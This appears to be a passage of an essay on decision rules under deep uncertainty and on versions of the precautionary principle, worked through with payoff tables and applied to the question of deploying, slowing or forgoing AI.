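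The same is true of the last row, although the two outcomes are equally bad. The fear of losing control rests on claims about how companies train AI systems and what goals the systems end up with. The hope of stopping a pandemic rests on claims about how fast AI could help people design and make vaccines. Somebody could refute one set of claims without affecting the other, so "it might kill us, but it might save us" is no reason to treat the two probabilities as equal.

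## What do decision rules without known probabilities recommend?

Some of a technology's possible harms and benefits have different causes, so they don't cancel out. A government with no well-founded probability for either still has to decide, and since about 1950 economists and statisticians have proposed rules for such decisions. The rules are easiest to compare if we apply them all to the same invented case.

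Suppose the government can deploy a technology at once, go slowly with it, or forgo it. The technology may turn out to be good, disastrous, or harmless and needed to avert a separate danger, such as a pandemic. The payoffs measure how good each outcome is, counting everything the government cares about.

| | Good | Disastrous | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 | −100 | 50 |
| Go slowly | 60 | −20 | 0 |
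| Forgo | 0 | 0 | −60 |

The "Needed" column represents Cowen's point that refusing a technology may not be safe either.

One option "dominates" another if it does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that the choice between two such options is easy, and the hard part is choosing among options that nothing dominates. No option in the table dominates another. If the government were sure that the technology could not be disastrous, deploying would dominate both alternatives, and the government would need no further rule.

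### Worst cases, averages and regret

We first consider only the Good and Disastrous columns. Under the maximin rule, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100 for deploying, −20 for going slowly and 0 for forgoing, so maximin recommends forgoing. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this approach in 1950 because he was concerned about how to choose starting probabilities, as Manski explains in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

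*Great Expectations. Part II* describes maximin as treating nature as an adversary who picks the worst state for us whatever we do. That makes sense against a strong chess player, but a drug does not become toxic because a regulator approves it. Maximin also considers only the worst outcomes, so it would still recommend forgoing the technology if the good outcome of deploying it were worth a million instead of 100.

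We could instead give the two columns equal weight, following the principle of indifference. The averages are then 0 for deploying, 20 for going slowly and 0 for forgoing, so the government should go slowly.

Minimax regret leads to the same choice for a different reason. An option's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus that option's payoff. We choose the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

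| | Regret if good | Regret if disastrous | Regret if needed | Largest, first two columns | Largest, all columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Go slowly | 40 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Forgo | 100 | 0 | 110 | 100 | 110 |

Regret here means how far a choice falls short of the best one available, not an emotion. Manski values the rule because the largest regret measures how much worse we could do in ignorance than if we knew the truth.

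Suppose we add the possibility that the technology might be needed. The worst outcome of forgoing it is then −60, so maximin switches to going slowly. The averages become 16.7 for deploying, 13.3 for going slowly and −20 for forgoing, so equal weights switch to deploying. Only minimax regret gives the same answer as before. The other two rules now recommend a less cautious option, even though nobody has learned anything new about how likely the technology is to be good or disastrous.

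The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that we give some weight to the best outcome as well as the worst. If b is the weight on the worst outcome, an option's score is

(1 − b) × best payoff + b × worst payoff.

Deploying scores 100(1 − b) − 100b, or 100 − 200b, and going slowly scores 60(1 − b) − 20b, or 60 − 80b. Deploying is better if

100 − 200b > 60 − 80b,

which means that b is less than 1/3. With only the Good and Disastrous columns, forgoing scores 0, so the government should go slowly if b is between 1/3 and 3/4 and forgo the technology if b is higher. If we include the Needed column, forgoing scores −60b and is never best.

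In a table with two columns, b has the same effect as a probability of disaster. A government that declines to estimate the probability but sets b at 0.3 will act just like one that thinks disaster has a 30 per cent chance. Hurwicz meant b to express an attitude, so two governments with the same evidence could choose different values without either making a mistake about the technology.

### Can axioms settle the choice?

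*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of such rules, calls it disturbing that they can give opposite results. One response is to look for general conditions, called axioms, that any reasonable rule should meet, and to reject the rules that break them. The mathematician John Milnor began this work with *Games Against Nature* (1951).

Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow found a set of axioms under which only the best and worst outcomes can matter. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simple version of the proof. It relies on two conditions that sound harmless: relabelling the states makes no difference, and neither does merging two states that the options don't distinguish. Consider these options:

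| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A and B don't distinguish state 2 from state 3, so we can merge those states. A and B then each win in one state out of two, which makes them equally good. B and C each win in one state out of three, so they are equally good too. So A is no better than C, although A does at least as well as C in every state and better in state 2. If we also require an option with that advantage to be strictly better, the axioms contradict each other. A reader commenting on the proof suggested its lesson is that people who refuse to give scenarios probabilities have no principled way to weigh the ones in the middle.

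Equal weights preserve A's advantage but violate the condition about merging. They favor deploying the technology if the government lists three ways for it to be good and one way for it to be disastrous, but favor forgoing it if the government lists one good way and four disastrous ones.

Minimax regret violates a different condition, which is that adding an option nobody chooses should not affect the choice among the others. Suppose we add a crash programme worth 200 if the technology is good and −180 if it is disastrous. If we consider only those two outcomes, the largest regrets are now 100 for deploying, 140 for going slowly, 200 for forgoing and 180 for the crash programme. Adding the programme changes the recommendation from going slowly to deploying, even though the programme is not chosen. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that this kind of failure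 is very widespread.

Manski doesn't consider this a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret, since people who use it need not choose a dominated option. Dominitz and Manski (2026) add in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that they want to improve the results of actual decisions and don't value consistency between hypothetical choices for its own sake. That is a fair answer for a doctor choosing from a fixed list of treatments. But in politics people also dispute which options belong on the list, and a lobbyist could change the recommendation by proposing an option nobody wants.

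Minimax regret also follows from a set of axioms, eight in all, given by the economist Jörg Stoye. People who disagree about the rules can therefore usually trace their disagreement to particular axioms.

### Acting on a range of probabilities

These rules ignore any evidence about how likely the states are, but we usually have some. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of disaster, p, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, and the only other possibility is that the technology is good. The expected values are:

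| | Formula | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 − 200p | 80 | 20 |
| Go slowly | 60 − 80p | 52 | 28 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out the theory of maxmin expected utility, in which a person judges each option by its lowest expected value over a set of probabilities. The lowest values here are 20 for deploying, 28 for going slowly and 0 for forgoing, so under this rule the government should go slowly. The recommendation is less extreme than that of maximin, which was to forgo, because the government has ruled out probabilities above 0.4.

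However, deploying has a higher expected value than going slowly whenever p is below 1/3, and much of the range is below 1/3. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines a preference as "objectively rational" if the preferred option does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high. Preferring either deploying or going slowly to forgoing is objectively rational. Preferring going slowly to deploying is only subjectively rational, so a government that goes slowly can't tell its critics that the evidence requires that choice.

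A different cautious rule, minimax regret, recommends deploying. It selects the option whose largest possible shortfall in expected value is smallest. Deploying is worse than going slowly by at most 8, when p is 0.4, while going slowly is worse than deploying by as much as 28, when p is 0.1. Dominitz and Manski explain a similar result for a doctor who doesn't know the probability that a patient is ill and must choose between watching the patient and operating. In that case, minimax regret amounts to acting as if the probability were at the midpoint of its range. Here the midpoint is 0.25, which is below the 1/3 at which deploying and going slowly have equal expected value.

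The recommendation depends as much on the limits of the probability range as on the rule. If the upper limit were 0.3, the lowest expected values would be 40 for deploying and 36 for going slowly, so maxmin expected utility would recommend deploying too. To use this rule, the government has to judge whether the probability of disaster could be above 1/3, which is similar to making the forecast it hoped to avoid.

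### Ellsberg's urn and the dislike of unknown odds

Many people are more cautious when they don't know the odds, and some think this is reasonable. The best-known evidence is a thought experiment in Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You can win $100 by betting on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

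- Would you rather bet on red or on black? Most people choose red.
- Would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"? Most people choose "black or yellow".

No probabilities fit both answers. If you choose red because you think it more likely than black, you should also think "red or yellow" more likely than "black or yellow", since yellow adds the same probability to each.

Ellsberg collected his answers informally. He reported that many thoughtful people, including Leonard Savage, kept to their answers after he explained that these violated Savage's axioms. Others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms, and a minority preferred the unknown odds. In their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) say that later experiments have confirmed the common preference for known odds.

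Ellsberg thought that these people were responding to what he called ambiguity, which depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and whether it agrees. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret can't explain their choices, because the two bets in each pair have the same best payoff, the same worst payoff and the same maximum regret. Maxmin expected utility can explain them, because it compares the bets' lowest expected values. The share of black balls could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest expected value is $0 for a bet on black and $33 for a bet on red. It is $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow".

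Somebody who finds black and yellow equally attractive could also toss a coin to decide which to bet on. She would then have a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the mixture in the urn. One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, uncertainty aversion, is that if two gambles are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. They proved that anyone who accepts this axiom and a few ordinary ones must act as if following maxmin expected utility for some set of probabilities. But that set comes from the person's preferences, so a wide set could reflect a cautious temperament as much as poor evidence.

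Ellsberg suggested a less cautious rule, with the score

r × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − r) × (lowest expected value),

where r is how confident we are in the estimate. If the government's best estimate of p is 0.25 and its range is still 0.1 to 0.4, deploying scores 50r + 20(1 − r) and going slowly scores 40r + 28(1 − r). Deploying is better if r is more than 4/9. The choice now depends on the government's confidence in its own estimate, which is at least something that better evidence could change.

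Ellsberg also noticed that his rule favours current practice over innovation, "even perhaps at high risk", because people usually know the odds better for what they already do. This is probably the best support the theory of ambiguity gives for alarm. But it applies only if current practice really is better understood, and he warned that people may feel confident in the familiar because they ignore "some treacherous possibilities". Someone who agrees with Cowen that we cannot stand still would say that forgoing AI has ambiguous consequences too.

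In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a "smooth" model, which takes account of every probability in the set and not just the worst. It applies the idea behind ordinary risk aversion to uncertainty about probabilities. First we give each possible probability p a weight m(p). Then we score an option by

the sum of m(p) × f(expected value if the probability is p),

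where f is a curve that rises more slowly at higher values, so that a bad expected value counts for more than an equally distant good one. Suppose the government thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. If f is a straight line, deploying is worth 50 and going slowly 40. If f(x) is √x, they are as good as certain payoffs of 45 and 39, so deploying is still better. If f(x) is −1/x, which expresses a stronger dislike of ambiguity, the certain payoffs are 32 and 36, and going slowly is better.

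This model has the advantage over maxmin expected utility of separating what people believe, shown by the weights, from how much they dislike ambiguity, shown by the curve. But somebody has to choose both the weights and the curve. A person who can't say whether the probability of disaster is nearer to 0.1 or 0.4 will find it hard to justify equal weights, and facts about the technology don't determine the shape of the curve.

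### Is it irrational to avoid ambiguity?

Ellsberg's choices violate what Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same payoff in some state, that payoff should not affect the choice between them. In each of Ellsberg's pairs, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. You would be indifferent between them if you knew the ball was yellow, so you should choose as you would if you knew it was red or black, and that choice is the same in both pairs.

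Bayesians also complain that cautious people count bad possibilities twice, once in their best estimate and again when they look at the worst case. Ellsberg's imaginary cautious person replies that he would trust his best guess "if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are high he also wants to know how much he might lose. His reply explains why someone might want to follow the rule, but it doesn't show that he will do better by following it.

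The objection from later choices is harder to answer. Suppose a woman who follows maxmin expected utility will win $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she will be told so and can then bet on red or black. Beforehand she plans to bet on black, because that gives her a 2/3 chance of winning overall, while planning to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and the probability of red anything from 1/3 to 1. She now prefers red and abandons her plan, although she knew she might hear this news. If she foresees the switch, she should be willing to pay up to $33 to commit to black in advance, so that she can't respond to the news.

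She could avoid the switch by sticking to her original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that this leads her to care about sunk costs, money she has already spent and can't recover. Suppose she can get the prize for yellow only by paying beforehand. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on black when the ball isn't yellow, and if she doesn't pay, it is to bet on red. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she faces the same choice with the same prizes whether or not she paid, but under her plan, her bet depends on whether she did. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would find this absurd.

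A defender could answer that the prize for yellow mattered to her plan because, together with a bet on black, it gave her known odds. She may think that a good reason to carry the plan through. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, described the debate over whether it is rational to let a prize she can no longer win influence her as still heated.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's results as a habit carried over from ordinary life. An opponent who offers a bet may have manipulated the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets whose odds we don't know, and people do the same with an urn that nobody has rigged. Ellsberg had noticed that his subjects might wonder whether the urn was rigged. If the explanation is right, caution is more reasonable when a company with unpublished test results asks for a licence than when the uncertainty comes only from nature.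 A Bayesian can allow for the company's motives by raising the probability of harm, without a special rule for ambiguity.

But the Bayesian approach doesn't supply the missing probability. Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge in *Rejoinder* (2009) that it doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. In our example, a Bayesian who puts the probability of disaster at 0.30 will deploy, and one who puts it at 0.35 will go slowly.

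A stronger Bayesian objection is that rules based on extreme outcomes depend too much on which states people list. Adding a one-in-a-million state barely changes an expected value unless its payoff is enormous, but it can reverse a decision under maximin. Dominitz and Manski observe that if the list is too short, we may wrongly rule out a good option as dominated, and if it is too long, we may be unable to rule out bad ones.

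Dominitz and Manski propose giving each state a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1, according to how far it belongs on the list, and multiplying the regrets in that state by this number. Suppose that in the original three-column table, the Disastrous column has a membership of 0.4 and the others have 1. The largest weighted regret of deploying falls from 100 to 40, while that of going slowly is still 50, so minimax regret now recommends deploying. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1. They also allow for a state that nobody has described. But somebody still has to decide whether to give the Disastrous column 0.4 or 0.6, and Dominitz and Manski say it remains to be seen whether people will find the idea useful in practice.

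### When the disaster is far worse

The disaster in the table is a loss of 100 units, no larger than the gain from a good outcome, but people who worry about extinction have a much larger loss in mind. Suppose the disaster is a hundred times worse, so that the payoffs in the disaster column are −10,000 for deploying, −2,000 for going slowly and 0 for forgoing. If the only other possibility is that the technology is good, going slowly has a higher expected value than deploying once p is above 0.5 per cent, and forgoing is best once p is above 2.9 per cent.

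If the range for p is still 0.1 to 0.4, forgoing is best at every probability in it, so people should agree on forgoing however much they dislike ambiguity. But if the range is 0.1 to 4 per cent, each of the three options is best at some probability in it. Maxmin expected utility recommends forgoing, and the government would need a very precise forecast to show that this was a mistake.

However, a worse possible disaster does not always lead the rules to recommend forgoing the technology, because their recommendations also depend on how much going slowly would limit the damage and on what happens if the technology is needed. The table below includes all three states and changes only the payoffs shown.

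| Deploy, if disastrous | Go slowly, if disastrous | Go slowly, if needed | Forgo, if needed | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −20 | 0 | −60 | Go slowly | Go slowly | Deploy |
| −10,000 | −2,000 | 0 | −60 | Forgo | Forgo | Forgo |
| −10,000 | −20 | 0 | −60 | Go slowly | Go slowly | Go slowly |
| −10,000 | −2,000 | 0 | −10,000 | Go slowly | Go slowly | Go slowly |
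| −10,000 | −2,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | Tie | Deploy | Deploy |

If going slowly means a small trial that people can stop in time, a disaster under that option means a loss of only 20, and all three rules recommend going slowly. They still do if the separate danger is as bad as the disaster, provided that a slow start leaves time to avert the danger. If a slow start would be too late, minimax regret and equal weights recommend deploying. The largest regret is then 10,000 for deploying and 10,050 for each alternative, so the choice depends on a difference of half a per cent between payoffs that nobody could estimate so exactly.

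The government knows equally little about the probabilities in every row, yet each of the three options comes out best in at least one row. Deep uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to choose among them. The government also needs some idea of how bad the outcomes would be and whether going slowly would contain them, and it has to decide how cautious to be.

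## Does unpredictability justify precaution?

Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle for threats to health and the environment. Under weaker versions, uncertainty about whether something is harmful does not justify postponing protective measures. Stronger versions treat that uncertainty as a reason to require such measures, and only these versions come close to the argument for alarm.

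### What the wordings require

The most widely cited version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government can still decide that the threat isn't serious or that the measure costs too much, so it could accept Principle 15 and go ahead with almost any technology.

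A group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others went much further at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened them and published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It said that when an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established the causes, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. It did not require the harm to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective. SEHN complained that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left injured people with the difficult task of proving what had injured them. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, combined the Rio and Wingspread texts in *We support the precautionary principle*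 (2001). It wanted proponents to prove "harmlessness" and dropped the word "cost-effective" from the Rio wording.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a middle position. It says regulators should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and that sometimes they should then do nothing. Any measure they do take should be proportionate to their chosen level of protection, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, consumers in Europe usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives. The Commission would move this burden to the producer in particular cases but not as a general rule. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS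 (2015), reports that the principle still has no universally accepted definition, and that most experts don't think it calls by itself for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

These differences would have mattered in 1925, when Yandell Henderson warned about leaded petrol. Under the Rio wording, the Surgeon General's committee could not have rejected a ban merely because nobody had proved that exhaust fumes were poisoning the public, but it could still have rejected one as too expensive. The Wingspread wording would have required the manufacturers to show that the fumes were safe.

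None of these rules, however, would have given anyone a reason to stop CFCs in 1928. They apply only once somebody has identified a threat, a condition the Commission states explicitly, and nobody had identified one for CFCs. If asked for evidence of safety, the makers could have supplied it using the tests of the day. The usual wordings cover suspected harms whose causes are unproven, so they don't apply to unforeseen consequences.

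### Should bad forecasts count for more?

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a more general reason for caution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979). He argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, we should give more weight to the bad one, because we can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. In his view, evolution can survive many mistakes because its steps are small, whereas technology takes large steps toward distant goals, which can fail in many more ways than they can succeed. Technologies also gather momentum, so we may be free to take the first step but not to refuse the later ones. Finally, he thought nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, though people may gamble with their own property.

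The point about missing the target is a counting argument, with the usual weakness that engineers don't aim at random. The point about gambling is much stronger because it doesn't require disaster to be likely. But it covers only technologies that might end humanity or ruin its future, so it doesn't apply to most nanodevices or food additives. It also assumes that refusing the technology isn't an equally large gamble. Jonas allowed people to stake everything to avert a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good. Someone who believes we need AI to survive the next pandemic could therefore accept his rule and still build AI.

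In 2004 Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to enhance human beings, proposed the opposite rule, the proactionary principle. He considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, perhaps critical, to humanity. He therefore argues that people who want to restrict a technology should have to show that the restriction's benefits outweigh its harms, including lost opportunities, and should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. He is right that banning a technology can also harm people.

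But if nobody can predict what a technology will do, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses, whatever the technology. Each side assigns that burden according to its beliefs about technology's record. More gives it to the critics because he believes, as Hayek did, that innovation usually does good. The Wingspread group gave it to the proponents because they believed that past activities had done enormous damage, and they listed asthma, cancer and ozone loss among their concerns.

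### The charge of paralysis

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle would forbid everything. In a 2003 article quoted in Grant and Quiggin's *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), he argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation, inaction and every step in between carry some risk. A regulator who must reject whatever might do harm has to reject both a new drug and a ban on it, since patients might die without the drug. Sunstein thinks people get advice out of the principle only by ignoring some of the risks.

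This is a good objection to the Wingspread wording, although the statement also requires people to examine the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing. It doesn't affect the Rio wording, which only forbids using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to stop a stronger principle from ruling out every option by requiring proportionality. A precaution must pass the same test we used to condemn the activity, and among the precautions that pass, we should prefer the less costly. Suppose the test rules out anything that has a scientifically plausible way of causing a catastrophe. Burning coal without limit fails because of the warming, and shutting every power station tomorrow fails because people would starve. A gradually rising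 carbon tax passes, so the principle recommends the tax.

Steel's requirement works well here because the tax has no catastrophic risk comparable to that of the warming. With AI, people can describe a route to catastrophe if companies go ahead and another if they stop. We could raise the standard, by requiring better evidence or a worse catastrophe, until only one route met it. But the answer would then depend on comparing two forecasts, which people who say that nothing can be forecast have no way to do.

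Martin Peterson, another philosopher, argued in 2006 that the principle is incoherent as a rule for decisions that might be fatal. He interpreted it as requiring us to prefer whichever option is less likely to end in death, if the deaths would be equally bad. He then proved that no rule can meet both this requirement and a few other conditions he considers reasonable. The condition that conflicts most with this requirement is, roughly, that a large enough advantage of some other kind can make up for a small enough increase in the likelihood of death. For example, a woman who followed the principle couldn't drive to her sister's wedding if driving were even slightly more likely to kill her than staying home, however much she wanted to go.

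Peterson's proof counts against giving precaution absolute priority, but not against rules that allow trade-offs, such as Principle 15, which covers only "cost-effective" measures. Peterson also accepts that the precautionary principle might still help decide what to believe or who should bear the burden of proof.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives precaution priority only in a narrow range of cases. He recommends maximin, the worst-case rule, when four conditions hold:

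- We have no reliable probabilities.
- We care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner took the first three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. This version avoids paralysis because it doesn't apply when caution is also dangerous, but for the same reason it seldom applies to the technologies people argue about most. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases cares a great deal about the gains, and someone who agrees with Cowen denies that any option guarantees an acceptable minimum. Gardiner thinks climate change is a more promising case, since rich countries could cut emissions without giving up much that matters to them. Even there, the rule couldn't be applied in total ignorance, because the fourth condition requires a judgment about which disasters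 are realistic.

### Ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and four colleagues argued in 2014 that only one kind of harm deserves absolute priority. They call it ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and that nobody can reverse. If an action has a probability p of causing ruin each time we take it, the probability of ruin after n times is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the risk of ruin is one in 1,000 each year, the chance that it will have happened is about 10 per cent after a century and 63 per cent after 1,000 years. In the long run ruin is almost certain, and no benefit can compensate for it because nobody is left to enjoy it. Taleb and his colleagues would therefore forbid any action suspected of carrying a risk of ruin unless scientists were nearly certain that it was safe. They answer the charge that this rule would cause paralysis by exempting actions that risk only local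 harm, which people could still weigh against their benefits in the usual way. Crossing the road is exempt, for example, because it puts only a few lives at risk.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. If it starts at 1 per cent a year but halves every year as people learn to control the technology, the total probability of ruin is only about 2 per cent, however long they use it. The calculation also leaves out the risks that remain if we refuse the technology. For example, natural dangers might have a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity each year, and a new technology might add a further one in 1,000 chance each year for fifty years but then remove the natural dangers for good. Over 1,000 years, the probability of ruin would be about 5 per cent with the technology and 10 per cent without it. So even someone who cares only about avoiding ruin needs to estimate both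 risks.

People also disagree about which technologies could cause ruin. Taleb and his colleagues argue that genetically modified crops could, because modified genes can spread and farmers plant the same varieties all over the world. They don't think nuclear power could, at least on a small scale. Weitzman was just as concerned about fat tails, but doubted that modified crops would spread in the wild. Accepting the argument about ruin doesn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how the plants behave.

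### Reasons to expect surprises

None of these arguments provides a way to allow for a harm that nobody has thought of. Grant and Quiggin start from the fact that people can learn from past surprises. A regulator may remember many decisions in which she later discovered possibilities she had missed. She can infer by induction that she is probably missing something now, even though she can't say what. If the earlier surprises were mostly bad, she can also infer that a poorly understood project is exposed to bad ones.

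The induction has a weakness, because nobody ever discovers that she had thought of everything. Taken alone, the induction would make the list of possibilities behind every decision look incomplete. But Grant and Quiggin allow that long experience with a familiar kind of project can justify treating the list as complete, so their regulator would be suspicious of a new nanodevice but not of another road bridge.

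Grant and Quiggin propose two rules. Under the strong rule, if some option is safe from surprises, the regulator excludes every option exposed to bad ones. She usually has to reject the project without examining it. She can't even pay for a study, because it might reveal a hazard and leave her with only the cost of the study. Grant and Quiggin find this perverse. Under their modified rule, she may choose an option exposed to surprises if it comes with a fallback that would limit the loss to less than the project would gain if there were no surprise.

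A made-up example shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose a project has a hidden hazard with probability s. The project is worth 10 without the hazard and loses 100 with it, and a study costing 2 would reveal the hazard in time to stop.

| Choice | Expected value | Best if s is |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 − 110s | below 2% |
| Study first, then go ahead if there is no hazard | 8 − 10s | between 2% and 80% |
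| Reject without a study | 0 | above 80% |

If a study is impossible, s must be above 9 per cent for rejecting the project to be better than going ahead. The possibility of a bad surprise therefore doesn't by itself justify the strong rule. The regulator can't make this calculation, because she doesn't know s or what the hazard would be, but an outside observer who knew the whole situation could. Grant and Quiggin prove that such an observer would recommend the modified rule over the strong one whenever a bad surprise is less likely than not.

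They also use the model to explain why a regulator might reverse the burden of proof. Suppose a company would benefit from a project, other people would suffer any harm, and the company has to pay for the study. If the regulator approves projects that nobody has studied, the company has no reason to look for hazards, because a study costs money and might lead her to refuse the licence. If she rejects unstudied projects, the company has to pay for a study to have any chance of a licence. This is probably the best argument for reversing the burden. It applies even if disaster is unlikely, as long as the company can find out more and needs a reason to do so.

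The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe defects in more than 10,000 babies around the world. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the American application at the Food and Drug Administration from 1960, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking the company for more. When doctors abroad reported babies with deformed limbs in late 1961, the drug still had no American licence. Kelsey's demand for proof protected Americans from a consequence that nobody had foreseen when she first made it. But it did so because people in other countries had already taken the drug, and there would be no such warning about a technology that the whole world adopted at once.

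John Hathcock, who worked for an American nutrition industry body, made the standard complaint about reversing the burden of proof in *The Precautionary Principle* (2000), a paper on new foods. He argued that proving safety is impossible. That is true if proof means ruling out every harm that anyone might ever discover. Grant and Quiggin require only enough information to satisfy the regulator. But they also assume that the study reveals any serious hazard, which no study of CFCs in 1928 could have done. Reversing the burden of proof is useful against hazards that a company could find if it looked.

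Grant and Quiggin accept part of Sunstein's objection. Their rules require an option that is safe from surprises, and they acknowledge that without one, the precautionary principle may rule out every decision. In *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*, Quiggin (2013) looks for such an option in climate policy. He thinks stabilising the climate qualifies, because economists understand the cost of cutting emissions fairly well. He estimates that a 90 per cent cut between 2010 and 2050 would cost about 3 per cent of national income, with a range of 1.8 to 4.2 per cent. Business as usual doesn't qualify, because it leads to carbon dioxide concentrations outside all human experience.

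Quiggin also looks for a fallback. If governments aimed for 450 parts per million of greenhouse gases and the climate then turned out much worse than expected, emergency measures might bring the effective level down to about 350. Those measures might not be enough if the starting level were higher. If warming instead turned out to be mild, the unused coal and oil would still be in the ground. Quiggin admits that some of the emergency measures, such as putting particles into the stratosphere, could have unforeseen effects of their own. His confidence about the cost of such rapid cuts is also open to question. But he does give reasons for thinking that one option would bring fewer surprises. Anyone who wants to apply the rule to AI would have to give similar reasons for thinking that holding back from AI would bring fewer surprises than going ahead.

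### Giving weight to the unknown

Dominitz and Manski include surprises in the calculation by adding a "residual state" to the list of possibilities. In this state, none of the listed possibilities is true. They weight it by a degree of membership, like the others. Nobody knows the payoffs in this state, so they set limits on how much the options' payoffs could differ.

Suppose a risky option leads a safe one by 10 when we add up the weighted payoffs in the listed states, but the safe option would lead by 30 to 80 in the residual state. We multiply the safe option's lead by the weight on the residual state and compare the result with 10.

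| Weight on the residual state | Safe option's weighted lead there | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 to 8 | Risky |
| 0.2 | 6 to 16 | No verdict |
| 0.4 | 12 to 32 | Safe |

The risky option is better for any weight up to 0.125, because 80 × 0.125 is 10. The safe option is better for any weight of 1/3 or more, because 30 × 1/3 is 10. Between those weights, the regulator needs another rule. If she uses weighted minimax regret, and the safe option's largest weighted regret in the listed states is also 10, she should choose the safe option for any weight above 0.125.

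It is hard to say how much weight the unknown deserves, even in hindsight. Dominitz and Manski mention a study of American monetary policy that began its analysis in 1960 and needed starting probabilities for three economic theories. Economists had not yet developed two of the theories, and the study gave each of those two a probability of 1 per cent. In 1959 both belonged in the residual state, and nobody could have named them or given them probabilities.

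The limits matter even more than the weight. By setting the lower limit at 30, the regulator has assumed that the safe option does better whatever the surprise. If she thinks instead that the safe option might do anything from 50 worse to 80 better, no weight is high enough for the first method to favour it, and at any weight above 0.125 that method gives no verdict. Minimax regret would still favour the safe option, but only because the possible gain of 80 is larger than the possible loss of 50. Dominitz and Manski openly present the precautionary principle as an assumption that surprises would hurt the risky option more. The method clearly shows what follows from that assumption, but provides no evidence that it is true.

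### Are most surprises unpleasant?

Many unforeseen consequences are good. Aspirin was sold as a painkiller for decades before doctors found that it helps prevent heart attacks. Wilhelm Röntgen was studying electrical discharges when he discovered X-rays in 1895. Even thalidomide turned out to be an effective treatment for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a cancer of the bone marrow. In basic research, most surprises are welcome, and finding them is one of the main aims.

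There is some reason to expect that a finished product's undiscovered side effects are more likely to be bad, because its makers have already searched for benefits and advertised the ones they found, but have had less reason to search for harms. This supports caution about a chemical that everybody will breathe or eat. It is a weaker reason for caution about a general-purpose technology such as electricity or computing, because most of its benefits come from uses that other people invent later. Banning such a technology would prevent those inventions, and nobody would know which benefits had been lost.

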